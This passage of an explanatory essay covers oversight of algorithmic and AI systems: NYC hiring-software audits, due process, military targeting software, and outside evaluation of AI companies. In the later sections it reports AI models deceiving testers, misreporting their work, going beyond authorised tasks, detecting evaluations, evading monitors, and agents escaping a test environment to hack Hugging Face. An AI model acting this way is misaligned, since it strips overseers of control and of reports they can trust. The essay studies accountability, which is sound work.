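| Data protection authority | Can demand data and inspect premises | High under EU law | Strong on data law | Can fine and halt the use of data |
| Paid private auditor | Whatever the client or contract allows | Low if the client chooses and pays | Often strong on models | Can refuse a favourable report |
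| Court | Can order disclosure in a case | High | Relies on experts | Binding orders and damages |
| Journalist | Leaks, interviews and records requests | Independent of the institution | Varies | Publicity |

Audit offices can examine systems that nobody has complained about. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements, but the court could not order the other six to stop. The Dutch data protection authority had stronger powers and fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits affair in December 2021. By then the tax authority had stopped using its risk model, and the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another.

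American inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, which gives them good access but makes them vulnerable to removal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate them.

Courts can sometimes rule against an institution because it kept its system secret. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to look for possible fraud. The court found that because the state had refused to reveal the risk model, nobody could check whether the intrusion into people's privacy was justified. But somebody has to sue first, and people often need a journalist or a records request to learn that they have grounds to sue, as with Medicare's WISeR pilot.

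### New York's hiring audits

New York City made private auditors the main inspectors of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers must have an independent auditor test certain tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

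The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio,

*share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group.*

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in their paper *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11.

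*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also do not settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision. An audit of the tool alone would miss any bias the recruiter adds.

Employers also do not have to act on a bad result, according to city guidance described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But a rejected applicant might use the published figures in a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to avoid the audit. They can do so easily because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders have no way to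 check.

Employers published only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone.

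### The audit of the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published an audit of its enforcement. The comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with made-up complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

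The comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's work. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had a workbook for such investigations and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it made little use of either.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But most test calls had been misrouted, so a lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found, and the comptroller had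 no power to compel it.

Enforcement may now become stricter for other reasons. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a more aggressive approach across the department's work. The comptroller has had slower results with the city's own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations and still relied on agencies to report their own tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, meant to evaluate those tools and take complaints from the public, was due by June, but as of September the city had announced only six budgeted posts.

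### Who pays the auditor

The private auditors in New York work for the employers they audit, so a strict auditor may lose customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit whatever the true level was.

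For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team remeasure some of the same chimneys. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced pollution.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Bias in a hiring tool is also harder to measure than smoke. But New York could copy the experiment's main features without changing what its audits measure. The city could collect a fee from employers, choose the auditor and recheck a sample of the results. The staff who recheck them would need to be more capable than those who found one problem in 32 audits.

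### Appeals and due process

Appeals let the people affected by a decision challenge it themselves. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while the dispute is resolved. The claimant must be able to speak, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial person must decide and give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

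Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court ruled that disability benefits could stop before a hearing, as long as one was available afterwards. It weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. The majority thought disability claimants were generally less desperate than welfare claimants. The dissent pointed out that George Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped.

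Suppose the benefits agency offered a €100 hearing before each of its 4,500 demands, and the hearings caught 400 of the 500 wrong ones. They would cost €450,000, or €1,125 for each wrong demand prevented. Under this test, they would be worthwhile if a wrong demand did the claimant more than €1,125 of harm. But to make this argument, a claimant needs to know the error rate, which usually only the agency or an auditor can find out.

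Appeal results are a poor substitute. The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about whether the reversal rate was 58.6%, counting only appealed decisions, or 3.3%, counting all decisions. As with the figures alleged against UnitedHealth, neither rate shows how many unappealed decisions were wrong.

Hearing appeals one at a time can also hide a pattern of errors, as it did under Robodebt. To reveal such a pattern, a tribunal could record why it reversed each decision and send an auditor the totals for each reason. The auditor could then sample the cases nobody appealed.

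People can sometimes use due process to challenge the method itself. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston's teachers go to trial on the argument that they could not defend themselves against scores they could not check. The teachers did not have to prove that any particular score was wrong. The school district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

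### Who guards the guardians?

In New York, auditors check the software, the city department checks the auditors, and the comptroller checks the department. Each new checker may be careless or biased too, and it is not obvious where the chain should end.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2008), based on his Nobel lecture. Economists who design rules often assume that somebody will enforce them, but the enforcers have their own interests. Hurwicz argued that the chain of guardians can end with people who enforce the rules because they think it is right, if they have the power to intervene.

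The scandals suggest that such people are fairly common but often lack that power, as Sandra Palmen did at the Dutch tax authority.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), would rely less on finding good people. He borrows from democracies, which assume that officials may fail and design institutions accordingly. His six principles could apply to the benefits agency as follows:

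- **Justification:** reviewers and managers give reasons that others can examine.
- **Periodic mandates:** the people who oversee the model serve for fixed terms and must then be reappointed or replaced.
- **Collective decisions:** several people make the most important choices, such as how many wrong flags to accept.
- **Limited competence:** the manager who sets the workload does not also judge whether reviewers have enough time.
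- **Justiciability and accountability:** a court can review decisions, and overseers can face consequences.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can see how the oversight works.

These principles make it harder for one person's failure to go unnoticed, but they take time, because a committee is slower than a manager. Committee members can also shift responsibility onto one another, which brings back the problem of many hands.

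Another way to end the chain of oversight is to have checkers check one another. Suppose two inspectors each save 10 by neglecting their work and lose 50 if the other exposes them. Each will work properly if the chance of exposure is above 20%. But if both work properly, neither finds anything, and checking the other starts to seem a waste of time. The chance of exposure then falls until neglect is worthwhile again. Reviewers of a very accurate model lose motivation in the same way, and sentinel cases, where the right answer is already known, can help with both problems. The comptroller's test calls were sentinel cases for a regulator, because the comptroller knew where each call should have gone.

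A circle of overseers also fails if its members depend on each other, as Australia's Ombudsman depended on the department that ran Robodebt. If a scandal could hurt two inspectors, both may prefer to stay quiet. Mutual checking is most likely to work when each body can get its own evidence, answers to different people from the other, and can act without the other's consent. New York's comptroller met the first two conditions but not the third.

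### When to stop adding checks

Each additional round of review catches fewer errors per hour. Suppose the benefits agency's first reviewers spend 333 hours catching 500 of the 1,000 wrong flags, or 40 minutes per error. A second team that rechecks all 4,500 approvals and also catches half of the remaining errors finds 250, at 72 minutes each. A third team finds 125, at 136 minutes each. Later teams would probably find even fewer, because they will tend to miss the same difficult cases. Rechecking a random sample of 200 approvals takes only about 13 hours and is enough to estimate roughly how many errors remain. This is a better use of an outside inspector's time, as long as somebody is required to act on the result.

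Late inspection and slow approval can both cause problems. The comptroller's audit of Local Law 144 came out nearly two and a half years after enforcement began, and by then employers may have replaced some of the tools. Waiting for approval can hurt people if the model would have made better decisions than the officials working without it. A council could approve a system for a limited trial, then consider the reviewers' results and vote again before the agency may continue. It would still have to decide which software updates need fresh approval. Requiring a vote on every update would mean twelve votes a year for a vendor that changes its model monthly, but if no updates needed approval, the agency could soon be using a model that the council had never considered.

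## Who checks the overseers when the work is secret?

A council that votes on a model, or an auditor who rechecks its decisions, must first know that the model exists. Armed forces often keep their models secret, along with their targets and the evidence used to choose them, because an enemy would use the information. AI companies announce their products but withhold much of the evidence about how dangerous they are, partly because competitors would use it. In both institutions, the insiders whose decisions could kill many people also control how much outsiders learn about those decisions.

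### What a commander should have known

Military law has long had a way to punish commanders for what their subordinates do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by troops under their effective control. Prosecutors must show that the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated. Because the test includes "should have known", commanders cannot protect themselves just by not asking what their troops are doing.

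Convictions are still hard to obtain. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, for murders and rapes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander could do from another country.

Models also make command responsibility harder to establish, because it depends on a subordinate's crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An officer who approves a strike on a man whom software has wrongly identified as a fighter has usually made a mistake, and software cannot commit a crime at all. There may then be no crime for the commander to be responsible for.

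Here the responsibility gap that Matthias described is smaller in law than it looks. A commander who orders attacks knowing that they will hit civilians can be directly guilty, whatever the subordinates believed. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets. A state owes reparation for its forces' violations even if no soldier is guilty. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposed going further and making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof of fault.

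### The American rule on human judgement

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often take it to mean that a person must approve each shot. A commander might exercise that judgment beforehand, by choosing where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.

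Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded. Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Everyone in this process works for the Pentagon, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive that governs these reviews and, until 2029, to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves.

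The directive is also limited to weapons, and much of the AI used in targeting isn't part of a weapon. If a program suggests whom to attack, but an officer approves the name and a pilot drops the bomb, the program does not select and engage a target by itself. Homeland Security used similar reasoning to exempt tools that only support a decision. Yet such a program may matter more to the person it names than the bomb's guidance system does.

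### Twenty seconds per name

The most detailed public account of such a program comes from leaks. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army let officers use the lists widely about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% to be correct.

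Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the same account, the army at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

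Both accounts include a human check, so the dispute is mostly about how thorough that check was. The army's rules cannot settle it, because officers could skip an independent examination even if the rules require one. Access logs, if the army kept them, might settle it by showing how long officers had each file open and which evidence they looked at. Outsiders have neither the logs nor the sample behind the 90% figure.

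If the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking whether a target is male would catch few of these errors. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. Spending twenty seconds on each of the 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending four minutes on each would take about 2,470 hours, which 20 officers could do in roughly 15 eight-hour days. Most of these people were on a list long before anyone attacked them, so a shortage of time is only a partial excuse, although a unit under fire cannot always wait.

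The figures also bear on command responsibility. Commanders who had measured an error rate of one in ten could hardly claim that they had no way of knowing about the errors. It would be much harder to prove that accepting the rate was a crime. The army could argue that soldiers have always attacked on uncertain information, and no international court has said how many misidentifications are too many.

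American plans involve short reviews too. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the targeting software Maven, describes a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to strike a target. It also reports that about 20 people using the software could do work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would take 72 seconds of one person's time. The goal comes from exercises and doesn't show how carefully anyone reviews targets in combat.

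### Armies that investigate themselves

Long observation does not always prevent mistakes. In August 2021, American drone crews followed a car around Kabul for about eight hours before a strike killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. America's most senior general called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after the *New York Times* used security camera footage to show that the supposed explosives were probably water containers. The Air Force's inspector general then blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

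That investigator had access to everything but belonged to the institution under investigation. Australia sought more independence in a similar arrangement by appointing a judge, Paul Brereton, to lead an inquiry for the inspector general of its armed forces, with the power to compel witnesses to testify. In 2020 Brereton reported finding credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. He found no credible information that senior commanders had known, so he did not hold them criminally responsible, but he thought they bore moral responsibility for what happened under their command. The defence minister stripped some of them of medals in 2024. An inquiry with enough power can get secret evidence and lead to some punishment for commanders, though this one took four years to report.

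Other overseers are independent but lack access. When the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in November 2024, it found reasonable grounds to believe they were responsible, as civilian superiors, for deliberate attacks on civilians. But the judges said the prosecution's material allowed them to make findings on only two incidents. Israel rejects the accusations and the court's jurisdiction.

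Vendors also have some power. Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. But Microsoft had not learned this from its own monitoring, because it does not read its customers' data, and a customer that loses a service can move to another vendor.

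### The decision in Geneva

Governments may eventually agree on common limits. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

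Even a binding treaty might not affect a system like Lavender. Diplomats usually define autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Under that definition, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has intervened. A rule about the quality of that approval would cover more of the AI that armies already use, but it would be much harder to verify. Inspectors can examine a weapon, but they would need an army's operational records to see how its officers make decisions.

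### Who decides that a model is safe enough?

A reviewer at a benefits agency approves one claim at a time, but an AI company that releases a model, or lets its own staff use it, exposes everyone to whatever the model does next. Employees test the model and report the results, executives decide whether to deploy it, and the board can overrule the executives. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations and a board committee that oversees safety. At Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish is the responsible scaling officer, who administers the company's safety policy.

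These people know more about the models than any outsider, but they also have much to gain from releasing them. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that they sometimes withhold a model anyway. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model. It had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar".

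OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the decision, so its internal check had some force. But outsiders can't tell how strict the standard is, or how many other models only just met it. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated and was better at evading monitors in some tests. If models behave well because they detect a test, meeting the same standard is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

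Withholding a model from customers also does not settle what it may do inside the company. The year's most serious public incident did not involve a released product. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

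### An evaluator inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the best view of these companies of any outsider. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both.

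So far METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that the risks from AI-automated research were low and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it (METR, 2026). Among other faults, the argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly chosen questions. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access to internal data later that year, so criticism need not end a reviewer's relationship with a company.

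From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and internal forecasts, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

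METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more.

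Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted and that its findings depended on that material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than METR would like.

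Such rights vary from one engagement to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But they had seen little besides the company's own report, so they had less to reveal and the veto mattered less.

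### Just under two

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

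The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

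On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The announcement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore agreed that it had reached the threshold but did not fully accept METR's interpretation of the present. METR may have hastened the decision, but it was not the only cause, because McCandlish had already promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

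Anthropic wrote this threshold, judged whether the company had met it, and largely decides what has to happen as a result. METR can disagree publicly, but it cannot make the company slow down.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

Outside evaluators depend on employees who can tell them what to look for. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how uncertain the rules for such conversations are. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had all worked on safety questions that extended beyond a single company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

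OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times, reports that a news site published details of OpenAI's model designs in September. The company suspected the researchers of leaking them to Ryan Greenblatt, who was helping METR with its investigation. Security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose but says its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told reporters that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on the blog thezvi.

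The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders and never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

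Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. Whoever is right, employees who do not know exactly what got their colleagues fired will probably avoid anything similar, including permitted conversations with an evaluator. Clear written rules for talking to auditors, which Korbak suggests, would help the company as well as its staff.

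### Employee-like access

Both companies have now invited evaluators to work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access", and argued that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic still withholds some information from them, including the architecture of its models.

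OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

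OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but critics say the actual arrangements give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

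The restriction on conversations seems the most harmful of these. Someone worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to raise it with an evaluator who must first tell the company. Approved staff may be honest and still not know about the problem.

### What three states require

Evaluators have access only because the companies agreed to it, but three American states have passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws.

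| Law | What it adds | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, whistleblower protection | How much risk to accept, and the first judgement on whether an incident counts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, a published framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The content of the framework and the decision to release |
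| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | The decision to release, even after a critical audit |

A regulator can hold a company to a framework it has published. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, follow its own framework and avoid materially false statements about the risks or the framework. The developer can still choose a lenient standard, as long as it publishes that standard and follows it. It can also redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the redacted and full versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

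The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A break-in that injures nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, counts only if it fits another part of the definition. One other part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the company must first decide whether that has happened. The report also goes to the state, which may not help the victims. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

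SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to deal with it. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients. The three researchers might therefore have been protected for warning people inside OpenAI about a specific and substantial danger, but not for sending messages to METR or Greenblatt. Extending the protection to reports made to evaluators the company has let in would close this gap without permitting leaks to competitors.

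Fines are unlikely to worry the largest companies. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer under these laws. A finding that a company had lied about its safety would probably hurt it more by driving away customers and investors.

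The Illinois audits could have more effect than the fines, because the company will no longer decide whether an outsider looks. New York's experience with hiring software shows that the audits' effect will depend heavily on the details. If auditors check only whether the company followed its own framework, a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass. And if the company chooses and pays its auditor, it may prefer one that finds little.

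### Good reasons for secrecy

Both institutions have real reasons to keep some things secret. If an army published the patterns its software looks for, militants would change their phones and habits, and an informant named in a target file could be killed. An AI company that published how it had doubled its pace would help others do the same. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement. The company was about to sell shares, so the argument also served its interests, but it may still be right.

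| | Armed forces | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Military investigators can see secret files; courts and journalists abroad mostly cannot | Evaluators see a great deal, by agreement, and the company chooses what to withhold |
| **Independence** | Investigators usually belong to the same institution | Evaluators are separate but need the company's goodwill |
| **Consequences** | Courts can imprison people, but rarely convict senior commanders | Evaluators can publish a criticism; boards can stop a release and states can fine |

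On this comparison, AI companies have recently let in more outsiders than armies have, but armies face much harsher laws. Neither has an inspector with full access, real independence and the power to stop a dangerous practice.

Such an inspector could still see work that is kept secret from the public. Members of Congress's intelligence committees already read classified files about spying, and their counterparts could read METR's unredacted report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, suggests that Congress subpoena the report. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, but a few inspectors with security clearance would add little to the risk from the hundreds of employees who already know.

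An army could publish some figures a year later without revealing much: how long its officers spent on each target, how many targets they rejected, and how many in a random sample proved wrong. The public would then learn whether 20 seconds per target was typical. Commanders might object that even old figures reveal how fast they can work, but an enemy would learn much less from them than from the targeting criteria.

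Somebody also has to decide which redactions are justified, and it should not be someone the missing passage might embarrass. In an American criminal trial, the judge can read relevant classified evidence in private and decide whether a summary would be fair to the defendant. METR had no comparable judge to appeal to. If it thought Anthropic had removed too much, it could only tell its readers that something was missing.
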